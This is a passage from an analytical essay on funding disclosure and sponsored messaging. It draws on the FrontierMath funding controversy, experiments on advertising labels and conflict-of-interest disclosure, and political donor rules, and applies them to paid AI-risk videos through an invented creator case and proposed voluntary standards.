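This problem can be worse for research organisations, because the funder may sell the product they are measuring. In November 2024 Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of original maths problems. The best models of the time solved fewer than 2% of them. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, and Epoch AI kept most of the problems secret so that companies could not train their models on the answers. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Epoch AI disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

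In January 2025, critics objected to Epoch AI's late disclosure of OpenAI's funding. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, explained on LessWrong that the contract had barred the organisation from revealing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3. Epoch AI had told some, but not all, of the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, and it had not named the company. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them.

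The mathematicians might have refused to take part, or asked for different terms, if they had known whose product their problems would test. People who read about o3's score also had no way of knowing that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had most of the answers. That access doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but it was a reason to wait for an independent test.

Besiroglu called the lack of openness a mistake and said that Epoch AI should have refused any deal that left contributors uninformed. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors at the start who was paying, who would see their work and what it was for. It also withheld from OpenAI the solutions to about 50 problems. A much lower score on those problems than on the rest would suggest that a model had seen the other solutions.

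## What disclosure does to audiences and to paid speakers

Epoch AI's late disclosure of OpenAI's funding upset people partly because they might have acted differently had they known. Disclosure rules also assume that knowing about funding can change what people do, and psychologists and economists have tested this assumption. In a doctoral dissertation, Daylian Cain argued that disclosure protects people only if they can work out how much the payment influenced the speaker and correct for it, and only if the disclosure itself does no harm. Cain thought these conditions often aren't met. People also have to see the disclosure.

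### Do people notice labels?

Some news websites carry sponsored articles, which companies pay for and which look like the site's own stories. Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans tested in two experiments how a label's wording and position affected whether readers recognised such an article as advertising. Netimperative reported that readers were seven times as likely to recognise it when the label said "advertising" or "sponsored content" as when it said "brand voice" or "presented by". Eye tracking showed that 40% of readers noticed a label at the top of the page, where publishers usually put it, 60% noticed one at the bottom, and 90% noticed one in an outlined box in the middle of the story.

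In the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*, Wojdynski wondered whether readers would get better at spotting native advertising as the novelty wore off. There is little sign that they have. Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News* describes a later experiment by Wojdynski and a co-author, in which fewer than 10% of a representative sample of 800 US residents recognised a labelled article as commercial. In studies of this kind, the share is typically below one in four.

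Sponsors gain clicks when readers confuse adverts with news. Aribarg (2019) found that an advert styled like the surrounding news got more clicks than an ordinary display advert in the same position. But the display advert drew more attention, more people recognised its brand, and readers trusted the website more when it carried that advert.

In *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising*, Boerman and Van Reijmersdal reviewed 21 studies and concluded that awareness of disclosures is "rather low". Noticing one prompts people to think of the message as an attempt to persuade them. Many of the other experiments in this section made sure that participants saw the disclosure, so their effects may be larger than those on an ordinary audience. If a label lowered a message's credibility only for viewers who noticed it, and one in ten did, its average effect on the whole audience would be a tenth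 of the effect in a laboratory where everyone noticed it.

### Do labels make messages less persuasive?

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 473 estimates from 61 papers that compared sponsored content with and without a disclosure. It expressed each effect as a correlation, where zero means the disclosure made no difference. The right-hand column below converts the average correlations into the approximate position a typical person who saw the disclosure would take among 100 people who did not, ranked from lowest score to highest. Position 50 means no effect.

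| Outcome | Average correlation with disclosure | Position in the line |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | 0.26 | 70 |
| Understanding that it aims to persuade | 0.26 | 70 |
| Resisting the message | 0.11 | 59 |
| Finding the message or source credible | −0.13 | 40 |
| Liking the brand | −0.11 | 41 |
| Intending to buy or act | −0.02 (not statistically significant) | 48 |

Labels therefore did more to inform people than to put them off. The figure for intentions comes from a sample of 137,601 people, while no other outcome had more than about 5,600.

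Timing seems to matter a lot. Labels that appeared after the content had a correlation of −0.42 with credibility, compared with −0.01 for other labels. The pattern for liking the brand was similar. Someone who enjoys a video and only then learns that it was an advert may feel tricked. The studies being compared also differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that varied only the timing. Still, it suggests that a sponsor who wants to protect a message should label it early, which is also what viewers need.

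Labels with the word "advertising" helped people recognise adverts about twice as well as labels without it. Labels that named the brand made people more likely to remember it, so a sponsor gets some publicity from being named. Labels did almost nothing to help children and adolescents recognise adverts. The correlation between labelling and recognition was 0.02 for them and 0.30 for adults, although only ten estimates came from young people. Labels harmed brands less over the years, perhaps because people got used to the labels.

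The meta-analysis can't show what share of a message's persuasive effect survives a label, which is what a health agency or an AI safety group would most want to know. Most of the research compares people who saw a labelled message with people who saw an unlabelled one. Measuring how much the unlabelled message persuaded people requires a third group that saw no message. If the unlabelled message moved people by 10 points and the labelled version moved them by 8, the label removed a fifth of the effect. If the unlabelled message moved them by only 2 points, the same 2-point loss would remove all of it.

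### Do doctors discount trials paid for by drug companies?

Readers had good reason to discount the industry-linked reviews that Barnes and Bero studied. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) tested whether doctors discount funded research when the funding is disclosed.

The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* describes a study in which researchers wrote summaries of trials of three invented drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and chest pain, and sent three each to 269 doctors certified in internal medicine. The trials' methods were strong, weak or in between. Each summary named either a large drug company or the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) as the funder, or didn't mention funding.

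The doctors could tell strong trials from weak ones. When trials were equally rigorous, they found company-funded results less credible, and were less willing to act on them, than results with NIH funding or no stated funder. Only the funding line differed, so it must have caused the lower ratings.

It's harder to say whether the doctors were right. A summary can't show whether the company withheld data, left unfavourable trials unpublished or hired a ghostwriter, and doctors know that companies have done all three. The Japanese Spousal Smoking Study looked sound until one of its investigators revealed what it had left out. Some discount is therefore sensible, but nobody knows how large it should be. A doctor who ignores a good trial because a company paid for it may deny patients a useful drug. Three of the nine researchers disclosed in their paper that they had received money from drug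 companies or the industry's trade association.

In contrast, two European trials found little evidence that disclosure changes how doctors judge research. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* randomised French general practitioners among three versions of trial summaries and found no evidence that a statement about funding or conflicts had a large effect on their confidence. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* found that Dutch psychiatrists rated a trial of an invented antipsychotic as equally reliable and relevant whether or not it disclosed industry funding. They were more critical when the drug appeared to work. Psychiatrists who received visits from drug company representatives, or money from a company, found the trial more credible.

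The French result doesn't rule out a modest effect, so it may not conflict with the American one. But the Dutch psychiatrists were wary of the industry in general and still didn't apply that wariness to the trial they were assessing. If specialists who read trials as part of their work react this unevenly, there is little reason to expect the public to discount sponsored videos consistently.

### Do donors' names matter in politics?

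*Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), by Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky, reports an experiment on anonymous political money. They showed 1,213 people an attack advert that the super PAC American Crossroads had made against the Democrat Robin Carnahan in Missouri's 2010 Senate race. Some participants then saw a list of the group's top five donors and the amounts they had given, while others read a news article about the group.

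People who saw the list were more supportive of Carnahan afterwards, so the advert did less damage. A news article that named the top donors had no apparent effect. An article explaining that the group kept its donors secret weakened the advert more than the list did, according to Raw Story's *Disclosing donors hurts political attack ads but keeping them secret hurts worse* (2013). This suggests that a group with ordinary donors would do better to name them than to let a reporter write about its secrecy. But few viewers of an advert read such an article, so in practice many groups can expect to keep their donors secret without much harm to their adverts.

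A label that names only the sponsor may not help much. In a policy brief on experiments with US states' disclosure rules, Lesenyie reports that adverts disclosing only an uninformative group name mostly performed the same as adverts with no disclosure. *Reading the Fine Print*, an article on issue advertising, gives "Californians Against Higher Taxes" as an example of how ballot campaigns choose names that suggest a movement of ordinary people. The name "Build American AI" gives just as little information about who is behind the group.

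A 2015 analysis by the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found that adverts from unknown groups persuaded people better than adverts from candidates. Disclosing the groups' donors removed the difference (cited in Reuters, *A neat trick that makes political ads more effective*).

### Front groups before and after exposure

Pfau, Haigh and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns*, studied campaigns by corporate front groups with misleading names. They expected these campaigns to work because most people pay little attention to policy and judge a group by its name. Someone who cares about pollution may go along with a "Coalition for Clean Air" without asking who runs it.

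At least in the short term, the campaigns turned participants against the policy and improved their opinion of the front group. They didn't improve participants' opinion of the companies behind the group, because participants didn't know the companies were involved. When the researchers then told participants about the deception, the gains disappeared and participants thought worse of the companies than before.

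The experiment also tested inoculation, which means warning people that someone may try to change their minds and giving them weak versions of the arguments along with rebuttals. This protected them from the front group's campaign. Warning people in advance also has a practical advantage over exposing a campaign afterwards. Everyone in the experiment who saw the campaign also learned the truth about it, but most people who saw the unlabelled posts about Nvidia's chips will never read the Midas Project's report.

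Fake grassroots websites can also change opinions. In an experiment on global warming, people who used sites run by groups posing as citizens' movements became less certain about its causes and humans' part in it than people who used real grassroots sites. The two kinds of site presumably took different positions, so the result shows that the content persuaded people, but not how much the disguise added.

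### Why disclosure can make advice worse

*The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, points out that almost every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. The best-known evidence against relying on it comes from an experiment with jars of coins that Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published in 2005.

The researchers recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and made each one either an adviser or an estimator. Estimators guessed how much money a jar held and earned up to $5 for a guess close to the true value. They saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers could examine it closely, knew that every jar held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

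Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. The rest earned more when it was too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the truth. About half of these conflicted advisers kept their incentive secret. For the others, the advice form stated in large bold type, just below the suggestion, that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimate was. Advisers also earned a bonus for recording their own honest estimate, which let the researchers measure how much each one exaggerated.

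| Average across the jars (true value $18.16) | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, in secret | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's error, in either direction | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
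| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

This example uses rounded figures from the two right-hand columns. An adviser thinks a jar holds $17. If the estimator doesn't know about the conflict, the adviser adds $3 and suggests $20, and the estimator takes off $3 and guesses $17. If the form discloses the conflict, the adviser adds $7 and suggests $24, and the estimator, now more suspicious, takes off $6 and guesses $18. The guess is higher with disclosure because the adviser's exaggeration grew by $4 and the estimator's discount grew by only $3.

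Cain and colleagues offer a strategic and a moral reason why advisers exaggerated more. Strategically, an adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate more to compensate. Morally, the adviser may feel that exaggerating is fair once the form has warned the estimator. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later studies of both mechanisms.

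Listeners discount too little partly because a number can influence their judgment even when they know they should ignore it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States. Before answering, students saw a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some were also warned that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Students' answers moved strongly towards the suggested figures, and the warnings had no significant effect.

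The coin experiment has weaknesses. Advisers tended to underestimate the jars, so an inflated suggestion was often closer to the truth than an honest one. Estimators who knew about the conflict guessed almost exactly right on average. They lost money because their guesses were more scattered, as some discounted the advice heavily and others hardly at all. The rise in the average guess from $16.81 to $18.14 was not statistically significant, although the advisers' extra exaggeration was. Cain's next experiment, with 261 people, addressed some of these weaknesses by using detailed information about local houses, handwritten disclosures and partners who stayed together for several rounds. Disclosure had similar effects on earnings.

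In other laboratory experiments, disclosure helped when advisers faced penalties, feedback or professional norms. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that many of these experiments made the adviser's lying unrealistically obvious. Real advisers often believe what they say, so a listener who checks for deliberate lying won't find it and may conclude that the advice is safe.

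### Advisers who can refuse the money

Advisers in the coin experiment couldn't avoid the conflict of interest, but doctors can refuse a drug company's lunch and creators can refuse a sponsor. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested whether having this choice changes the effects of disclosure.

The advisers knew the number of filled dots in a large grid, and each advised someone who could see only a small corner of it. The listener earned $5 for an estimate within ten dots of the true number. In the first experiment, with 97 pairs, every adviser earned more if the listener guessed too high. Disclosure backfired again, as advisers who had to disclose this incentive suggested a number 92 dots too high on average, compared with 29 dots for those who didn't. Listeners reported less trust in advisers who disclosed, but their guesses were still further off than those of listeners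 who received no disclosure.

In the second experiment, 101 new advisers chose between earning $5 if the listener's guess was accurate and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. When the choice would stay secret, 63% chose the $10 option, which gave them a conflict of interest, compared with 33% when they had to disclose it. With disclosure, the average advice was much less inflated, and 35% of listeners guessed within ten dots, compared with 14% under secrecy. Most of the advisers who turned down the conflict of interest gave ethical reasons, and they earned less on average than those who accepted it.

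The few advisers who accepted the conflict of interest and had to disclose it did not exaggerate more than those who kept it secret. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that people may not feel licensed to mislead when they chose the conflict themselves. This finding is tentative because the groups were small (17 advisers disclosed a conflict).

A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, added a group who could choose whether to disclose. In that group, 24% took the conflicted deal, compared with 39% when nobody disclosed and 16% when everybody had to. All the advisers without a conflict chose to say so, and just over half of those with a conflict disclosed it.

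Voluntary disclosure probably worked so well because the researchers told listeners whenever an adviser had chosen to say nothing, which nobody does outside the laboratory. Jin (2015) found in a simple game that players revealed good news and held back bad news, and that the players receiving the information were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Similarly, Sah and Loewenstein cite research showing that films that studios don't show to critics in advance earn more than films with bad reviews, because some people don't take the missing reviews as a warning.

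### A long video by a trusted creator

The findings on noticing labels probably apply to online video with little change. A vague phrase such as "in partnership with" is closer to "presented by" than to "advertising", so many viewers won't understand that it refers to a payment. The findings on the best position on a page apply less to video, because viewers can't skim past a sentence that the presenter speaks aloud. They can still skip ahead or start halfway through, so some will miss a notice given only at the beginning of a 20-minute video. The evidence on timing suggests that a notice given only at the end works less well, and the SciShow episode's recommendation of ControlAI came at the end.

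The size of the credibility loss is much less certain. Eisend and colleagues analysed research on sponsored brands, and their findings may not apply to warnings about human extinction. People also judge someone they have watched for years differently from a stranger. In research that Cain cites, many patients accepted that gifts might affect doctors in general, but few could imagine their own doctor being affected. Fans of a creator may think the same way and discount the creator's claims too little. Cain also notes that people sometimes trust a speaker more for admitting a conflict of interest. But fans who feel deceived can turn on a creator quickly, as Hank Green found when viewers noticed the AI-written phrase.

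Whether disclosure would lead creators to exaggerate depends on how they are paid. The coin advisers earned more the higher the listener guessed. Creators whom Urban Legend paid for clicks, sign-ups or donations had a similar incentive, and a label could tempt them to exaggerate more. ControlAI's sponsored creators would have less reason to do so if they received a flat fee. They also speak under their own names to an audience they want to keep, while the advisers in the dot and coin experiments were anonymous.

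Sah and Loewenstein's finding fits creators better because creators can say no. Carl Brown refused ControlAI, and Kari Skubik refused Michigan's campaign for children's vaccines. If sponsors always required a clear label, more creators would probably refuse, and those who accepted would more likely be people who don't mind defending the deal in public. But the stakes in the experiment were $5 or $10, and few people would give up a $5,000 fee as easily. Refusals can also do harm, since some creators might turn down an accurate video on an important danger because they expect followers to call them sellouts.

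In the donor experiments, participants saw a short attack advert and answered questions about a candidate straight afterwards. The results suggest that a list of the people behind ControlAI or Build American AI would affect viewers more than the group's name alone, but that is an extrapolation, especially when the message isn't an appeal for votes.

None of the experiments above tested whether labels help viewers realise that several creators share a sponsor. Viewers would have to notice the label on each video, remember the sponsor's name from one week to the next, and discount the repeated warnings. Estimators in the coin experiment struggled to correct a single number even when the disclosure was printed beneath it.

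## How the cases compare, and what each precedent would ask of a paid AI risk video

The nine cases involve different payers and kinds of speaker. In most of them, the audience could see something about the payment but missed the important part.

| Payer | Paid messenger | Control of the words | What the audience could see | How the rest came out | Rule that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco companies | Scientists | Lawyers chose the scientists and edited some letters | At most, a note that the industry had "supported" the work | Lawsuits | Journals ask authors to declare funding, and some refuse tobacco money |
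| Drinks trade groups | Dietitians | The dietitians said the views were their own | "#ad" or a tag, often with no sponsor's name | Reporters compared the posts | FTC warning letters under existing rules |
| Drug companies | Doctors and patient groups | Varied; companies denied setting conditions for the groups | Often nothing | A register and a Senate inquiry | A wider register, still without patient groups |
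| Power and broadband companies | Hired crowds and invented commenters | Prewritten speeches and made-up comments | Speakers who said they represented themselves | A resident recognised a friend; official investigations | No federal rule; California banned faking comments with AI |
| Health agencies | Creators | Officials approved posts in Colorado | Usually the agency's name | Records requests revealed the sums | None |
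| Political campaigns and causes | Creators | From loose talking points to restrictive contracts | Often nothing | Rivals' complaints, campaign filings, reporters | Labels in California and the EU |
| The AI industry's political groups | Lifestyle creators; probably commentators on X | Suggested scripts | "Ad" without a sponsor, or nothing | An insider and traceable links | None |
| AI safety groups | Science creators and trainees | From complete freedom to a co-written script | Usually the group's name, rarely its donors | Mostly the groups' own announcements | None |
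| AI donors and companies | Reporters and a benchmark maker | Editors kept control of stories; OpenAI had most of the benchmark's answers | Donor lists on websites, notices on some stories | A complaint from OpenAI; its own launch of o3 | Voluntary policies |

### Whether the payment or the secrecy did the damage

Speakers who hid a payment usually suffered more than speakers who disclosed one. Coca-Cola's obesity network closed within four months of the first newspaper report, and the dietitians deleted their posts. Michigan's two physician assistants, who used a disclosure label, received some insults and lost some followers. Shaka Smith opened a video for Tom Steyer with the words "This is an ad" and drew only a few objections.

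This comparison makes secrecy look riskier than it is, because the table includes only hidden payments that somebody exposed, and nobody knows how many others are still hidden.

Some of the damage came from the payments themselves, and disclosure would not have prevented it. The hired speakers in New Orleans took up time at a two-hour hearing, so residents such as Danil Faust would have lost their turn even if the speakers had disclosed Entergy's funding. The tobacco lawyers looked for scientists who already doubted the evidence and gave them a larger audience. Disclosure would have helped readers allow for that, but scientists who disagreed with the doubters would still have had less money and fewer conferences.

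Audiences learned the sponsor's name more often than they learned who controlled the wording. The main exception is the published notes on Rational Animations' video for ControlAI.

Most of the larger campaigns also used middlemen. Each extra contractor made it easier for the funder to say it hadn't known what was happening, and harder to get the funder's name onto a label.

### Where the AI cases differ

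A paid video about AI risk has no product to sell, so most advertising law doesn't cover it. The lack of a product also makes the payer's motive harder to work out, whereas anyone can guess why a drinks lobby would pay for a post about sweeteners.

The facts about AI risk are also in dispute. Researchers could measure the effect of second-hand smoke, and health agencies had trial results to support their vaccine messages, but no trial can test whether AI will cause human extinction. Experts who reject claims of imminent danger argue that such forecasts overrate existing technology and underrate the complexity of the real world, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Other researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, think later systems could cause extinction. Viewers who can't settle this themselves have to decide whom to trust, so a hidden payment matters more here than in a post that repeated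 established medical advice.

Funders on both sides of the AI argument pay speakers, and each side has reasons to expose the other. The Midas Project exposed the industry's links on X, and OpenAI complained to NBC about the funding behind one of the network's reporters. This scrutiny partly makes up for the lack of a regulator, but neither side has much reason to investigate itself.

Some donors own shares in companies that their grantees want governments to regulate. A tobacco company stood to lose from research showing that second-hand smoke was harmful, but strict AI rules could raise or lower the value of Anthropic's shares. If a video discloses the shares, viewers learn that the donor has a financial interest, but not whether strict rules would help or hurt it.

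### An invented video

Suppose an American nonprofit called Steady Hand wants governments to limit AI. It hires Dana, a science creator, to make a 12-minute video on the risk of human extinction for $30,000, and will pay only after it approves the script. Steady Hand spends $5 million a year, of which $3 million comes from one investor who owns shares in an AI company. The video names no candidate or bill, and ends with a link to Steady Hand's website.

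The table shows what viewers would learn under each set of rules if it applied to Dana's video. Most of the rules don't.

| Rules | Would they cover this video? | Sponsor's name | The $30,000 | The investor | Script approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC rules | Almost certainly not | Yes | No | No | No |
| YouTube label | Arguably | No | No | No | No |
| EU regulation | Only if the video aims to influence a vote or a law | Yes | Yes | Only if the investor controls the group | No |
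| California's creator law | No | Yes | In campaign reports | No | No |
| Journal form | No | Yes | No | No | Not necessarily |
| Payment register | No | Yes | Yes, months later | No | No |
| Newsroom policy | No | Yes | Not necessarily | On a donor list | The policy would forbid it |

### What the advertising and platform rules would ask

Steady Hand sells nothing, so the FTC's rules almost certainly don't cover the video. The group's legal form is a second obstacle, because the FTC Act applies to a company organised for its own profit "or that of its members", according to the student advocacy group Veterans Education Success. Lawyers generally read this as excluding nonprofits, though the FTC has sometimes acted against them. *FTC lacks jurisdiction over nonprofits, even sham ones, court rules* (Tushnet, 2024) describes a case the agency lost after arguing that a nonprofit university really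 served a for-profit company.

The words about members' profit probably explain why the FTC could warn the American Beverage Association, a trade group. It would therefore be easier for the agency to act against a trade association of AI companies that hired creators to praise the industry than against a charity that hired them to warn about it. The FTC might have power over Dana because she runs a business, but her video would still not promote a product.

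A creator who asked the marketing industry for advice might well hear that disclosure is optional. The agency Currant Social's guide for creators, *FEC Disclosure for Political & Advocacy Content*, lets them decide whether and how to disclose paid work for nonprofits, but says organisations should never pressure them to keep quiet. The guide lists nonprofits' awareness campaigns under federal election rules, which don't cover Dana's video either.

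If the FTC's rules did apply, Dana, like the dietitians, would have to disclose the funding both aloud and on screen and, as the law firm Finnegan reads the 2023 letters, name the sponsor. Steady Hand couldn't avoid the rules by writing every line itself, because the FTC treats scripted words as an endorsement when viewers are likely to take them for the speaker's own opinion.

If Dana ticked YouTube's box for paid promotion, viewers would see a label that Net Influencer quotes as "Includes paid promotion". An earlier version of YouTube's instructions, *Add paid product placements, sponsorships & endorsements*, said that the notice lasted 10 seconds, or 1.4% of a 12-minute video. A viewer who noticed it might assume that Dana was about to advertise a product.

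Dana could also leave the box empty. In September 2026 YouTube announced that it would automatically detect undeclared deals in new videos. It may add the label itself and tell the creator, who may be able to remove it by certifying that it is wrong. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube will label brand deals that creators fail to disclose*, notes that AI-made videos can carry watermarks that software can find, but brand deals have no similar marker. A paid video that features no brand would presumably be even harder to detect.

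### What the political rules would ask

The EU's regulation could apply even though Steady Hand is American, because it covers political advertising that reaches the public in any member state, wherever the sponsor is based. Calabrese (2026) reports in *EU Regulation on Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising*, a guide for charities, that the official guidelines also count influencers as publishers and nonprofits as possible sponsors. Dana's video might fall outside the rules as it stands, but they would almost certainly apply if she ended by asking viewers to support an AI bill in the European Parliament.

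Dana would then have to publish more than under any other regime here. European Union rules require the label to link to a notice giving the sponsor's name, the sum paid and, where feasible, the number of views. If someone other than Steady Hand had paid Dana, the notice would name them too. The label must stay on the video when others share it, and an online publisher like Dana must enter the advert in a public EU database within 72 hours.

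But the notice would mention the investor only if supplying 60% of Steady Hand's budget amounted to control, and it has no entry for who approved the script, though viewers would probably want to know both.

European viewers are unlikely to see any of this on YouTube. When Google stopped selling political adverts in the EU, it also banned paid promotions on YouTube that count as political under the regulation, according to Google's *An update on political advertising in the European Union*. Dana could use YouTube's new country settings to keep the video out of Europe, or Steady Hand could remove the appeal to support the bill. Calabrese reports that charities already adjust their wording in this way. They may be allowed to advertise "donate to organisation X" but not "support our work on climate change". A strict labelling rule has done little for viewers where platforms ban the message instead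 of labelling it.

California's 2023 law would not apply, because no political committee is paying Dana to support a candidate or ballot measure. According to the California Assembly Elections Committee, legislators passed it because a committee had to put a disclosure on its own online adverts but not on posts it paid an influencer to make. The law closed that gap only for elections.

Another Californian rule comes closer. It requires adverts about a pending bill or regulation to include the words "Paid for by" and the payer's legal name, according to the text on CounselStack. It covers adverts that give the bill's number or name, or that describe its subject and say an official is about to vote or decide on it. Dana's video does neither. The FPPC (2025), California's campaign finance regulator, listed this section among several that would not take effect until the state certified a new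 filing system.

The most useful Californian precedent may be the rule for committees' own adverts. *Government Code section 84503* requires many of them to carry the words "Ad Committee's Top Funders" followed by names. According to LegiPlex, these are the committee's three largest contributors who have each given at least $50,000. Under the same test, the video would have to name Steady Hand's investor.

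### What medicine and journalism would ask

If Dana filled in a medical journal's disclosure form, she would name Steady Hand as her source of support but not give the amount. She would also have to list her own interests, including any shares in a company that the work could affect. None of the advertising or political rules would require a science creator who talks about AI to tell viewers whether she owns shares in an AI company.

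A payment register would record the $30,000, its date and its purpose, and researchers could see every other creator Steady Hand had paid. If it worked like the drug companies' register, however, they might wait up to a year and a half for that information, and a YouTube video may get most of its views in its first few weeks. The drug companies' register also names whoever paid the doctor, so a similar register would name Steady Hand but not the investor.

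Newsroom policies would require the biggest change, because they don't let a donor approve a story. A reporter could take Steady Hand's money to cover AI risk, but the group would not see the article before publication. Under the stricter policies, the newsroom would also list Steady Hand among its donors and add a funding notice to any story that involved the group. If Dana followed this precedent, she would have to renegotiate the contract to remove the script approval, because disclosing it would not be enough.

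### Options for a voluntary standard

No existing rule requires disclosure of everything that could matter to viewers, so AI safety groups and creators would have to assemble a standard themselves. Industry groups could use the same standard. A funder could adopt any of the five measures below without the others.

The easiest step is to name the sponsor aloud. Dana could say near the start: "Steady Hand, a nonprofit that wants strict limits on AI, paid me to make this video and approved the script. Most of its money comes from an investor who owns shares in an AI company." Those 35 words take about 14 seconds, or 2% of the video. She should also put them on screen, repeat the sponsor's name before the link at the end, and include the disclosure in any short clips, since most people who see a clip will never see the full video. About 85% of EU citizens think it important to know where political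 messages come from, including those that involve influencers, according to *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising* (2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. Disclosure will lead some viewers to stop watching and some creators to turn down the work. TikTok bans paid political content, so a creator who names a campaign group there also risks having the video removed.

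Saying who approved the script takes only a few extra words, but they have to be exact. "Approved" should mean that the sponsor could have stopped the video or withheld the fee. If Steady Hand only corrected factual errors, Dana should say so, and if it first saw the finished video on YouTube, she could say that too. Viewers may find the approval more off-putting than the fee, which gives sponsors a reason to give up approval. Steady Hand would then risk paying $30,000 for a video that leaves out the point it cares about most, as the SciShow episode did when it dropped the word "extinction".

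Naming main donors and their holdings would have greater drawbacks. California's test, which covers the top three contributors above $50,000, is simple, and a nonprofit could publish the names on its website and name only a dominant donor in the video. A statement that the donor owns shares in an AI developer would be easier to keep accurate than a sum, since the Omidyar Network's stake in Anthropic rose about 37-fold in two years. Steady Hand would have to ask its donors about their investments every year, and might lose the investor who provides $3 million of its $5 million. The disclosure could also mislead some viewers, who would hear "shares in an AI company" and conclude that the warning was disguised marketing, even if the rules Steady Hand wants would make those shares worth less.

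A public list of grants would let people see how many creators share a sponsor, which a label on one video can't show. Each entry could give the creator, the amount, the date and whether the sponsor approved the script, and the sponsor could publish it on the day the video appeared. Including unpaid collaborations would protect creators who worked for nothing from the assumption that they were paid. The list would take little effort to maintain, but it would be permanent, so a beginner who accepted $500 in 2026 might still appear on critics' lists of paid "doomers" in 2036.

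The last measure is a contract that leaves the creator free to disagree. Dana would get her fee even if the video called extinction unlikely, and she could criticise Steady Hand afterwards. The FTC's rule against paying only for favourable reviews supports this. The rule doesn't transfer perfectly, because viewers expect a campaign's own adverts to be one-sided, but they do expect a science creator to say what she thinks. The FTC's guides also tell advertisers to use an expert's endorsement only while they have good reason to think the expert still agrees with it. Steady Hand could check that Dana still agrees with a two-year-old video before promoting it.

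A funder that grants creators this freedom will pay for some videos it dislikes. The freedom also means less than it appears to, because the funder can choose creators who already share its views. The funder could partly address this by publishing how many creators it approached and how many refused.

### If only one side discloses

AI safety groups could object that a voluntary standard would handicap whoever adopted it. Suppose a safety group pays five creators to support a law and an industry group pays five others to oppose it. Each group picked creators who already agreed with it, so neither set of videos is evidence about whether the law is good. A viewer who assumes that all ten creators are independent, and that each is twice as likely to back the right side as the wrong one, will multiply the odds that the law is good by 32 for the first set and divide them by 32 for the second,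 so the two errors cancel out.

If only the safety group's videos name their common sponsor, the viewer discounts those five but still counts the other five, which moves the odds to 32 to 1 against the law. This leaves the viewer worse informed than if neither side had disclosed its sponsor.

The best reply is that the errors cancel only when both sides pay the same number of creators. If the industry group pays 15 and the safety group pays five, silence on both sides leaves the viewer's odds at 1,024 to 1 against the law, and disclosure by the safety group alone makes them 32,768 to 1. The viewer is badly wrong in both cases. Leading the Future has a reported budget of about $140 million, while ControlAI asks for $50 million a year in its plan, so safety groups would probably lose if both sides paid creators secretly. They would gain more from a rule requiring both sides to disclose, and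 it is hard to campaign for such a rule while hiding payments.

The objection also assumes that the safety side is the open one, which is only partly true. ControlAI's name is easier to find on its videos than Build American AI's was on the lifestyle posts. But Leading the Future has to name its donors, and ControlAI doesn't name any.

Dana also has an obligation to her viewers that doesn't depend on what the other side does. They follow her because they trust her, and they aren't part of the contest between the two groups.

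Supporters of the standard might add that secrecy hurts the other side once reporters discover it, as it did in Dowling and Wichowsky's experiment, but this argument fails when the discovery comes late or reaches few people. The links that the Midas Project traced to the marketing firm Urban Legend had been in use for more than a year before the project's report. A group that disclosed alone in the last month before a vote would probably lose some support, and a voluntary standard would not make up for that loss.

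### Harassed donors, dismissed claims and paperwork

A donor whose name appears beside a frightening video could face harassment. Donors to the AI industry's groups could reasonably say they face the same risk, citing the Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's home. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that an account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

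A threshold such as California's would keep small donors off the list, and the largest funders on both sides are already well known. If a donor has a specific reason to fear exposure, the nonprofit could let an outside auditor check the relevant facts and publish them without the name. Steady Hand might say that one donor provides 60% of its budget and owns shares in an AI developer. Viewers would then know about the conflict of interest, although they would have to trust the auditor. But if few people fit the description, it would identify the donor almost as surely as a name. Nonprofits would also be tempted to grant the exemption to any donor who asked, because they benefit from the gifts.

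Viewers may also reject true warnings because of who paid for them. The experiments suggest that a clear label slightly reduces a message's credibility, and that a label at the start reduces it less than one at the end. Dana can also give viewers ways to check the claims, such as links to the research and an interview with a scientist who disagrees. If the video depends less on trust in Dana, it will lose less credibility when viewers learn about the fee.

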